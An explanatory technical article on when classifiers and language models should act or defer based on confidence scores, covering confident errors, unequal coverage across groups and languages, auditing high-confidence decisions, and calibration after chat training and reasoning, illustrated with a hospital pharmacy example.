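For margins that are symmetric about their mean and have this property, Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time at full coverage, and never increases it otherwise. When most decisions are right, the mean margin is positive, so the wrong decisions lie further out in the tail, and each increase in the threshold removes a larger percentage of them than of the right ones. When most decisions are wrong, each increase removes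 a larger percentage of the right ones.

The theorem explains why deferral usually looks good on average, since most classifiers in use are right more than half the time. It also implies that deferral can fail for a group of inputs that the same classifier mostly gets wrong.

### A bell curve with a few confident errors

Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Jones and colleagues measure a two-label classifier's confidence as half the logarithm of the odds, so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to stated probabilities of 50%, 88%, 98.2% and 99.75%. On this scale, a classifier with these margins is perfectly calibrated.

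Now replace 2% of the inputs with errors at a margin of −4, where the classifier is wrong but its stated probability is 99.97%.

| Threshold | Coverage, bell curve only | Accuracy, bell curve only | Coverage with the 2% | Accuracy with the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 95.6% | 53.2% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 99.2% | 17.7% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 4.2% | 52.7% |

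Accuracy rises at every step without the confident errors, but with them it rises at first and then collapses. For every 1,000 inputs, the system makes about 175 errors at a threshold of 0, and only 20 of them are the added ones. At a threshold of 3, it acts on 42 inputs, and those 20 errors make up nearly half of them. The theorem doesn't apply because the distribution is no longer symmetric, and the collapse can't be predicted from the 82% accuracy at full coverage.

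The confident errors also change which policy is cheapest. At the pharmacy's prices, the bell curve alone costs about 4,050 per 1,000 inputs at its best threshold, about 1.5, compared with 5,000 for always waiting. Adding the 2% of confident errors raises the cost at that threshold to about 5,970, and no other threshold below 4 costs less, so the hospital should send everything to the pharmacist.

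Jones and colleagues extended the theorem to some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it also rises when the distribution is skewed towards correct decisions. They did not settle what happens when a mostly accurate classifier has margins skewed towards errors, as in the last two columns of the table.

### Misleading cues and the worst group

A classifier can make many confident errors on one group if it has learned a misleading cue, a feature that accompanies a label in most training cases but does not determine it. Jones and colleagues studied five datasets in which earlier research had found this problem. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the threshold rose.

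| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy on the worst group as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photo blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Rose a little, then fell |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A chest tube or other support device | Rose a little, then fell |
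| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Average selective accuracy rose on all five, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that deferral was working.

The classifier did worst on blond men in CelebA, who appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. It was wrong on more than half of this group, and its error rate rose with its confidence. This is probably because features typical of men push the score towards "not blond", so a blond man whose photo has many of them gets the wrong label with high confidence.

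Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. Some of these patients have not yet been diagnosed or treated, and the classifier would be most useful for them. In the X-ray test, Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened the cue by selecting training images in which the presence of a device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

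Even when deferral helped the worst group, it helped the others more. On MultiNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions at each threshold but spread them over the groups without favouring any. On all five datasets, the real classifier was less accurate on the worst group than the imaginary one. Results were similar when they instead calculated confidence from the variation between repeated runs with parts of the network switched off.

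They then tried group-robust training, which minimises the average loss on whichever group has the highest loss, rather than over all cases. The groups' margins and their accuracies at full coverage became much more similar. Accuracy on the worst group now rose with the threshold on every dataset, although a small gap from the imaginary classifier remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

This training requires a group label for every training case, though not for the cases the classifier handles after deployment, so someone has to know about the cue before training starts. A hospital could label orders by ward or age, but not by a faulty entry in the drug table that nobody has noticed.

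### Newer tests across languages

Those classifiers are now several years old, but recent studies of language models have found similar differences between groups. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared confidence scores in English and 16 African languages. The main test used seven open-weight models and 500 multiple-choice questions that translators had put into each African language. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. Random scores would give 50%.

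Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with its most confident answers, before it made errors at a higher rate than in English. The average was 7.6%. This standard is lenient, because the models got about 31% of the English questions wrong.

Part of the shortfall comes from low accuracy. The models were right about half as often in the African languages as in English, so even with a perfect ranking they could have answered only about 51% of the questions. Confident errors account for the rest of the drop, from 51% to 7.6%. Recalibration reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage was still 7.5%, so these real models show the same floor as the pharmacy example.

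The study doesn't establish that the language itself makes confidence worse. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was as low as in the African languages, the difference in ranking almost disappeared, because confidence ranks hard English questions poorly too. Most of the difference remained when Grimbly matched questions by their difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at nearly every difficulty level. Translating the questions into English removed about a quarter of the difference.

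Larger models did not close the gap. From the smallest to the largest version of one model family, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The largest version had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

### When one group waits more

A single threshold can also treat groups unequally without producing many confident errors. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial decision services, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, on 1,000 voice assistant requests in each of 51 languages. Each service chose what the user wanted from 59 options and acted if its score was at least 0.9.

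With OpenAI's model, coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In one case, users asked for the time in each language. The model chose the right option in all three, but its scores were 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so it would have answered the English speaker and made the other two wait. Among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, it acted on the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average.

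The answers above the threshold were usually right. The highest error rate in any language was 8.2%, so most of the harm was unnecessary waiting. The share of right answers that the system defers is

accuracy − coverage × selective accuracy.

OpenAI's model waited unnecessarily on 22% of all requests in English and 32% in Swahili. If each wait costs 5, these waits cost 1,100 per 1,000 English requests and 1,600 per 1,000 Swahili requests.

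Translating every request into English before classification reduced the difference to about 1 point on requests the classifier got right in both languages. Giving each language its own threshold, set for a 5% error rate, was less effective. English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages, because the scores also ranked answers better in English.

On another task, deciding how two sentences are related, OpenAI's model made confident errors far more often. At the same threshold, it was wrong on 29% of the answers it acted on in Urdu, the worst language. A hospital that tested only one kind of task in each language could therefore miss the more dangerous problem.

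People in small groups often wait longer because classifiers have less evidence about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold defers most often on the smallest subgroups. If the software holds far more orders for patients with a rare disease, those patients wait longer even when its labels for them are right. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could deliberately defer on people it would prefer not to serve and cite uncertainty as the reason.

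For each group, the hospital therefore needs to know both coverage and the error rate among the orders the software acts on. High coverage with many errors suggests a misleading cue, and low coverage with few errors suggests unnecessary waits. Low coverage with many errors, as Grimbly found at the English error rate, means that patients in that group wait often and still face many errors when the software acts.

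### Auditing the most confident decisions

Nobody reviews the orders that the software acts on, so confident errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that such errors are harmful because people put the fewest safeguards around confident predictions. To find these errors, the hospital has to send some high-scoring orders to a pharmacist anyway.

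A random sample gives the fairest estimate of the overall rate, but the pharmacist spends most of the time checking orders that are right. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed a two-stage search. Their program first groups cases with similar features and confidence scores. It then selects a few cases from each group for an expert to label, and draws more of the later cases from groups where errors have turned up, while still sampling the others.

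For example, suppose the hospital has time for 300 reviews and sorts its confident orders into four groups. It reviews 50 from each and finds 0, 0, 1 and 6 errors. It should use most of the remaining 100 reviews on the last group and a few on the others, in case their first samples had unusually few errors by chance.

Confident errors are a concern when there are more of them than the scores imply. A group of 200 orders scored at 0.99 should contain about two errors. Finding ten would be cause for alarm, even though 95% of the labels are right. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* recommends searching for this excess instead of counting every error above a fixed score. It gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats.

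Sometimes a very small audit is enough to find confident errors. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. The model gave a probability above 0.99 to 68.9% of its answers, but only 65.6% of those were right. A reviewer who checked 50 of these high-confidence answers would expect to find about 17 errors. Ranking the questions by the gap between the model's two highest-scoring options was still useful. When the model answered only the fifth of questions with the largest gaps, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

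Another way to find confident errors is to check decisions against simple rules that don't use the classifier's score. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied such rules to software that detects objects in video. For example, an object that vanishes for one frame and then returns was probably there the whole time. The rules caught errors at around the 94th percentile of confidence, which a check based on uncertainty would have missed. The pharmacy could compare every released dose with the manufacturer's stated maximum. This would catch an error in the software's own drug table, but only for drugs with a listed maximum and only if it was a kind of mistake that someone thought to write a rule for.

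### Splitting the errors by group

The obvious groups to check are those defined by what the hospital already records, such as ward, drug, age and language. But the errors may come from a narrower group inside one of these. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which describes a method for finding groups with high error rates, notes that the blond men in CelebA include subgroups such as young men and men with rosy cheeks. These subgroups may need different remedies.

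Searching for unrecorded groups usually requires people to label many cases. Zhang, Wald and colleagues reduced this work for a toxicity classifier in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). Their program selected errors that might share a cause, such as mistakes on comments about one demographic group, and an annotator judged whether they belonged together. For several groups, the program identified members with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

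A search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose the true error rate is 1% everywhere and the hospital checks 200 groups of 20 orders. Three or four of the groups will show an error rate of 10% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the groups found by such a search as candidates, not confirmed findings. The hospital should check each one on fresh orders before changing any rule, and it may need a large sample when errors are rare.

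An audit should also check the labels. After group-robust training, accuracy on two MultiNLI groups still dropped at very low coverage. Jones and colleagues examined the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled. Confident "errors" are especially likely to be labelling mistakes because a good classifier makes so few real errors. If the software is wrong on 5 of 1,000 confident orders and the reviewing pharmacist misjudges 1% of them, the audit will show about 15 errors, about 10 of them the pharmacist's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) suggests repeated labelling or an expert ruling on disagreements, and counts the extra work as part of the cost of an audit.

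### Weighting errors by severity

Once the hospital has a list of confident errors, it needs to know what each would cost. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate error cost to each of 15,000 questions for language models. The researchers showed other language models four questions at a time, asked which would have the worst and the mildest consequences if answered badly, and combined the choices into a single scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from 25 human annotators, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good enough to separate trivial errors from serious ones, but not to settle close comparisons.

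Their rule for when a model should answer is the break-even rule in different units. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses an amount L that depends on the question, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. A wrong answer therefore scores L + 1 less than a right one, and a refusal scores 3 less, so the model should answer if its chance of error is at most 3/(L + 1). This threshold is 50% when L is 5 and 1% when L is 299.

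Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and found that accuracy was a poor guide to total value. Three models answered almost the same share of answerable questions correctly, between 60.5% and 61.0%, but scored 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for value on a scale from 0 to 1. The severity of their errors can't explain the whole difference, because half the benchmark's questions called for a refusal and the model with the highest score also refused more of those.

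The models were also unreliable at judging severity. Telling them to consider the risk before answering, instead of giving them a simple hint about refusing, raised one model's score from 0.73 to 0.75 but lowered another's from 0.77 to 0.67. A hospital would do better to set the threshold for each type of order using its own estimates of how severe errors would be.

Deferral can also be less valuable than a count of errors suggests when many of the errors are minor. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weighted errors by how strongly human annotators had agreed on the label. Under their formula, an error on a case where all ten annotators agreed counts about seven times as much as one on a case where they split six to four. A classifier for toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error rate of only 1.8%, because most of its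 errors were on comments that people disagreed about.

Suppose the pharmacy's 30 errors on hard orders cost only 20 each. Catching them then saves 600 and the waits still cost 500, so deferral gains 100 instead of 2,500. Kang and Mussmann still found that weighted error generally fell as their classifiers deferred more, on all four real datasets and an artificial one.

Kang and Mussmann weight ambiguous cases as if little were at stake, which suits content moderation better than medicine, where doctors may disagree about a scan because the signs of a dangerous tumour are faint. They also warn that annotators may agree because they share a bias, or disagree about comments that affect a group few of them belong to. If the hospital has direct evidence of harm, such as records of injuries and extra days in hospital, it should use that instead of these weights.

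### If the average cost still falls

Despite these problems, deferral often lowers the average cost, which a manager might consider enough to justify it. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, compared accepting the most confident half of each model's decisions with accepting a random half. All six models listed made fewer errors on the confident half. The best model's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and the worst's from 46.4% to 33.2%. At the pharmacy's prices, though, only the best model would be cheaper than always waiting, because the other five were still wrong on more than 5% of their accepted decisions.

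The reply is also strong because raising a threshold never creates a wrong action, even for the blond men in CelebA. A group's selective accuracy falls when the system defers right decisions about that group faster than wrong ones, so the extra cost to the group comes from useless waits. Jones and colleagues measured only accuracy and left the cost of deferring and the fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

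But even when the average falls, another policy may be much better. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 orders are for dialysis patients, who need lower doses of many drugs. The software doesn't account for this, and all nine confident errors are on their orders.

| | Orders | Errors | Held | Errors caught | Cost of always acting | Cost of holding by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients | 50 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
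| Everyone else | 950 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 3,000 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 100 | 30 | 3,900 | 1,400 |

The hospital still saves 2,500 in total, but costs for dialysis patients rise by 50. Selective accuracy falls from 82% to 77.5% for these patients and rises to 100% for everyone else. If the hospital holds all 50 dialysis orders, they cost 250 and the day's total falls from 1,400 to 700. Splitting the errors by group shows where to make this saving, so it is useful even to a manager who cares only about the total.

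The average also depends on how common each group is. If the hospital opens a dialysis unit and these patients account for 300 of every 1,000 orders, holding by score costs about 6,000, more than always waiting would cost.

Finally, the calculation assumes that staff treat the released orders as they did before. Suppose pharmacists used to glance at every order on its way out and caught a third of the errors, so that always acting actually cost 2,600. If they stop looking because they trust the threshold to catch the risky orders, and only 9 of the 39 errors are among the held orders, the cost rises to 3,500. Deferring then loses 900, although the calculation showed a saving of 400.

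## Confident errors in language models

The hospital could also use a language model for screening. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the hospital tells it to answer only "correct" or "faulty", it works as a classifier, and there are four common ways to get a confidence score from it.

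### Four confidence signals

| Signal | How the hospital gets it | What it measures | How it can be high for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability of the token that gives the answer | How far that token leads the alternatives | Training can widen a token's lead without making it more likely to be right |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | Which number the model writes after such an answer | The model may write 95 or more after almost every answer |
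| Agreement | Asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts the most common answer | How stable the answer is | The model can repeat the same mistake every time |
| Second check | Shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is right | Whether the model accepts the answer on a second reading | The gap in knowledge that caused the mistake can also hide it |

All four scores come from the same model, so one wrong fact can raise them all, and their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. Suppose the model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a blood thinner. When judging an overdose, it may give "correct" a probability of 0.98, state a confidence of 95, give the same answer ten times out of ten and approve that answer on a second reading.

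Measuring agreement among several answers takes more computation than using token probability and may add little. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting which maths problems a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and a version that groups the answers by meaning scored 0.75. Asking the model beforehand whether it could solve the problem scored only 0.51. Yang and colleagues also found that models tend to attempt problems that are too hard for them.

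Researchers often measure ranking as Grimbly did, by how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random scores. Phalod (2026) used it in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* to test the second check on five small open models answering multiple-choice questions. The check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on a set of science exam questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on questions built around common misconceptions. For the smallest model, it lowered AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones.

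The large gain on the science questions is partly due to Phalod's weak baseline, which averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities in each answer option. Summing them instead gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.753 on the science questions and 0.742 on the misconceptions, without a second check. When the model deferred on a fifth of the science questions, its error rate on the rest was 27.1% with the second check and 23.5% with the sum, partly because the sum also changes which option the model picks. A hospital should therefore try different ways of combining token probabilities before it adds a second check.

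### What token probabilities can still do after chat training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer users. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer letter as the confidence score. A 2025 version covered 15 models.

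Most of the 14 models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. But their confidence scores still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.52 for the weakest model, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROC (correlation 0.83). The scores were worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on deliberately tricky questions about what a pronoun refers to, where average AUROC was 0.58.

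The later version also covered base models. Plaut reports that they are well calibrated and that their probabilities also predict correctness. Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

The researchers tested whether the ranking was useful by letting the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost 2. They set each model's threshold using only 20 labelled questions. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

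This scoring penalizes errors much less than the pharmacy's does. A wrong answer scores 3 points less than a right one and an abstention scores 1 point less, so the break-even error rate is one third. Twenty questions may be enough to find a threshold near that rate, but at a break-even rate of 5%, twenty questions would contain only one error on average. Even with this lighter penalty, five of the 14 models had negative scores after they were allowed to abstain, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

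### Errors among the most confident answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked only at the top of the confidence range. They took five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared the base and chat versions of each on 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Their confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. These are the results for answers that scored at least 0.95:

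| Model | Confident answers, base | Share wrong, base | Confident answers, chat | Share wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that chat training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Part of that increase came from the chat models giving two to four times as many confident answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong, which determines whether acting on them is better than waiting, rose by a factor of three to ten. With a break-even rate of 5%, it would have been better to act on the confident answers of every base model but to wait with every chat model.

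A stricter threshold helped only a little. Among about 5,500 confident answers from the Mistral chat model, dropping the least confident fifth raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%. If every wrong answer had ranked below every correct one in confidence, the same cut would have raised accuracy to 93%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%.

At the pharmacy's prices, 1,000 of the Mistral answers would cost the following:

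| Policy | Errors | Held | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all | 254 | 0 | 25,400 |
| Hold the least confident fifth | 178 | 200 | 18,800 |
| Hold all | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The held fifth had an error rate of 38%, so holding it saves a lot. But the other 800 answers had an error rate of 22%, and holding them too would save much more. Holding just the first fifth makes sense only if the break-even rate is between 22% and 38%.

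Agreement was even less useful among the confident answers. When the researchers repeated the questions with some randomness, the same false answer came back for 68% of the confident errors. The AUROC for agreement was 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, barely better than chance, while token probabilities reached 0.66 and 0.72.

### How chat training creates confident errors

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text in successive layers. Huang and colleagues treated each layer as if it were the last and read off the raw scores behind the token probabilities. For roughly the first 85% of the layers, the leading token was barely ahead of the runner-up. In the last few layers its lead grew to more than 4 points, or odds of about 55 to 1 over the runner-up. This happened for both right and wrong answers, so the size of the lead was little help in telling them apart.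 Such leads on wrong answers were rare in the base models but common in the chat models.

One explanation is preference training, in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The standard formula gives some reward for widening the gap between the two answers, however wide it already is. A model that doesn't know the relevant fact can still widen the gap by increasing the lead of whichever token it favours.

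However, the problem begins before preference training. For a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with published checkpoints, 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong. That share rose to 8% after training on example answers, 12% after preference training, and 13% after further training with automatically checked rewards. Limiting the gap can therefore address only part of the problem. In the researchers' own test, a limit reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass.

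The paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% with chat training, and in another it rises from about 36% to 48%. Confident errors increase sharply in both, so the main finding doesn't depend on which table is right, but the exact ratios may.

A model's internal activity can hold some information about whether its confident answers are correct. A simple classifier trained on the activity of Mistral-7B's later layers separated right confident answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.8. A developer with labelled cases and access to those layers might therefore get a better confidence score from them than from the output probabilities.

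### Why both findings can hold

Plaut and colleagues measured how well the score ranked right answers above wrong ones across all of a model's answers, while Huang and colleagues measured this only within the top band of scores. A right answer scored at 0.97 and a wrong one at 0.40 would therefore count in the score's favour in the first study but would not be compared in the second.

The Mistral chat model was wrong on 69% of the answers with a token probability below 0.95 and on 25% of those above. Using only the answers above 0.95 would raise its accuracy from 42% to 75%, but would keep only about 25% of its answers. The token probability is clearly informative, although it ranks the answers above 0.95 poorly.

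Which finding matters more depends on the break-even error rate, at which acting and waiting have the same expected loss. If that rate is one third, as in the abstention test by Plaut and colleagues, this model does better by acting on the upper group and waiting on the rest than by always acting or always waiting. If the rate is 5%, confident errors make waiting better even for the upper group.

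The tasks also differ. A model has less room to invent an answer when choosing among four options than when naming the director of an obscure film. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a score tested on one format will work on another.

### When a classifier reasons before it answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which usually makes them more accurate. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning also improves their confidence scores. The two tasks were deciding whether a text is unsafe and deciding whether an answer contains claims that its source documents don't support. They ran every model with and without reasoning, but tested models trained for one task only on that task. The score was the probability the model gave the label "Unsafe" (or its equivalent) after any reasoning.

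For a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B, the average results were as follows:

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the usual threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall (share of unsafe texts caught) when 1% of safe texts raise a false alarm | 40.0% | 13.8% |

Given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts and the usual threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier catches about 770 of the unsafe texts but also flags about 150 safe ones. A service that can accept only 10 false alarms has to raise the threshold above the scores of the other 140. Since many of those scores are close to 1, most of the unsafe texts also fall below the new threshold, and the classifier catches only 138. Without reasoning, more of the wrongly flagged texts have moderate scores, so the classifier still catches 400 under the same limit.

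The researchers examined how the scores became so extreme by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. In one example, a user made a safe request for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9%. The reasoning then included speculation that such a video might expose people to scams, and by the end the probability was 99%. Average scores for other false alarms rose in a similar way.

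A likely explanation is that the model predicts the final label from the text before it. After a paragraph arguing that a request is dangerous, "Unsafe" is the natural next word even if the argument is bad. The token probability then measures how well the label follows from the reasoning, but doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

Averaging the scores from the two modes can recover the benefits of both. If reasoning raises a false alarm to 0.99 but the direct answer scores it 0.30, the average is about 0.65, which a strict threshold excludes. Chegini and colleagues tested this on the second task with a larger model, QwQ-32B:

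| | Answers at once | Reasons first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | 51.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |

Averaging the results of reasoning first and answering at once requires two runs per case. The average had higher recall than either mode on all six datasets for this task. Its accuracy stayed close to that of reasoning first, so on two of the datasets it was about 5 points less accurate than answering at once. These results don't show that averaging would fix the safety classifier.

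Stated confidence did worse than token probability. On the safety task, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at a 1% false-alarm rate with token probabilities and no reasoning, and 10.0% with stated confidence. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none. One reason is that models tend to state a few round numbers. If 3% of safe texts get a stated confidence of 100, any threshold flags either all of them or none, so the only way to keep false alarms to 1% is to flag nothing.

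Reasoning sometimes helped. On questions about Covid research, where QwQ-32B rarely raised false alarms, reasoning increased its recall at the strict threshold from 26.6% to 70.6%. The effect of reasoning may also depend on model size. In Lynx, a model trained to detect unsupported claims, reasoning lowered recall from 46.5% to 35.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version but only from 55.9% to 52.7% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

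### Do these problems persist in frontier models?

Neither *The Alignment Paradox* nor *Reasoning's Razor* tested the leading closed models, and developers often don't publish those models' token probabilities. Recent studies of frontier models mostly use stated confidence, so they can confirm the general pattern but not the exact figures.

Overconfidence is still common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Across the models from all six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more.

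With GPT-5.6-sol, a threshold of 90 would catch few of the errors. On the 123 questions where the evidence was harder to find, it would hold only 5 answers. Four of those were wrong, so holding them is worthwhile, but the 118 answers above the threshold include 22 more errors.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still give a useful ranking, as Plaut and colleagues found for older models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gave a model 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Its scores still had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 3 of the 9 conjectures to which it gave at least an 80% chance, and 6 of the other 78. A mathematician could use these scores to decide which conjectures to look at first, but not as probabilities.

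The evidence on whether reasoning improves models' confidence estimates is mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving problems. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after solving, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, but in other subjects the confidence estimates given after solving were often better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's average squared error between stated confidence and outcome was about 0.12 with standard or high reasoning effort and 0.14 with low effort.

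These results can be consistent with *Reasoning's Razor*, which also found that reasoning improves average performance. The average over all answers can improve while the few errors among the most confident answers become harder to detect. A hospital with a strict threshold should therefore test the model at that threshold, with the reasoning setting it plans to use.

Agents' confidence is least reliable early in a task, when stopping would waste the least work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents' stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The best calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and a much smaller model did so by 38.

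### Questions that no answer would fit

Unlike the questions so far, some orders have no right answer because they refer to a drug that doesn't exist or leave out the patient's weight. Any answer a model gives to such an order is wrong.

AbstentionBench, a collection of existing question sets, tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the six kinds it includes: missing context, answers nobody knows, false premises, matters of opinion, ambiguous requests, and facts that have changed since training. The collection also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by always declining. In the version that paper used, 45% of the 8,220 questions were unanswerable.

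*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that, on AbstentionBench, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The paper also tests models on invented concepts and finds that their behaviour on these is a good predictor of their behaviour on real but rare ones. The hospital could likewise add a few orders for made-up drugs to a test set. The software should hold every one of them, so no pharmacist has to label them.

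*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary confidence scores rank right answers above both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but hardly separate the last two groups. This may not matter for deciding whether to hold an order, because both groups should be held, but it matters for choosing what to do with a held order. A pharmacist can correct a wrong answer about a standard dose, but if the patient's weight is missing, the software should message the ward. Choosing between these actions requires a separate signal for whether the question can be answered.

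### Errors on questions that people find easy

A hospital might let the model handle every order that looks easy to a pharmacist and hold the rest. That would work only if the same tasks were easy for people and models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, most of them released after the questions were finished in July 2026.

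The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row, and the best five averaged 85.8%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would do this only about 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of the groups. A good confidence score could make use of that concentration, but the researchers didn't collect confidence scores.

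Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions. A pharmacy that uses a model to read scanned or handwritten orders should therefore test that step separately. A misread dose can be reasonable for the drug, so later reasoning would not reveal the mistake.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday work. The questions weren't trivial for people either. A person working without tools correctly answered the original question in 90.8% of the groups, a lower share than the best models.

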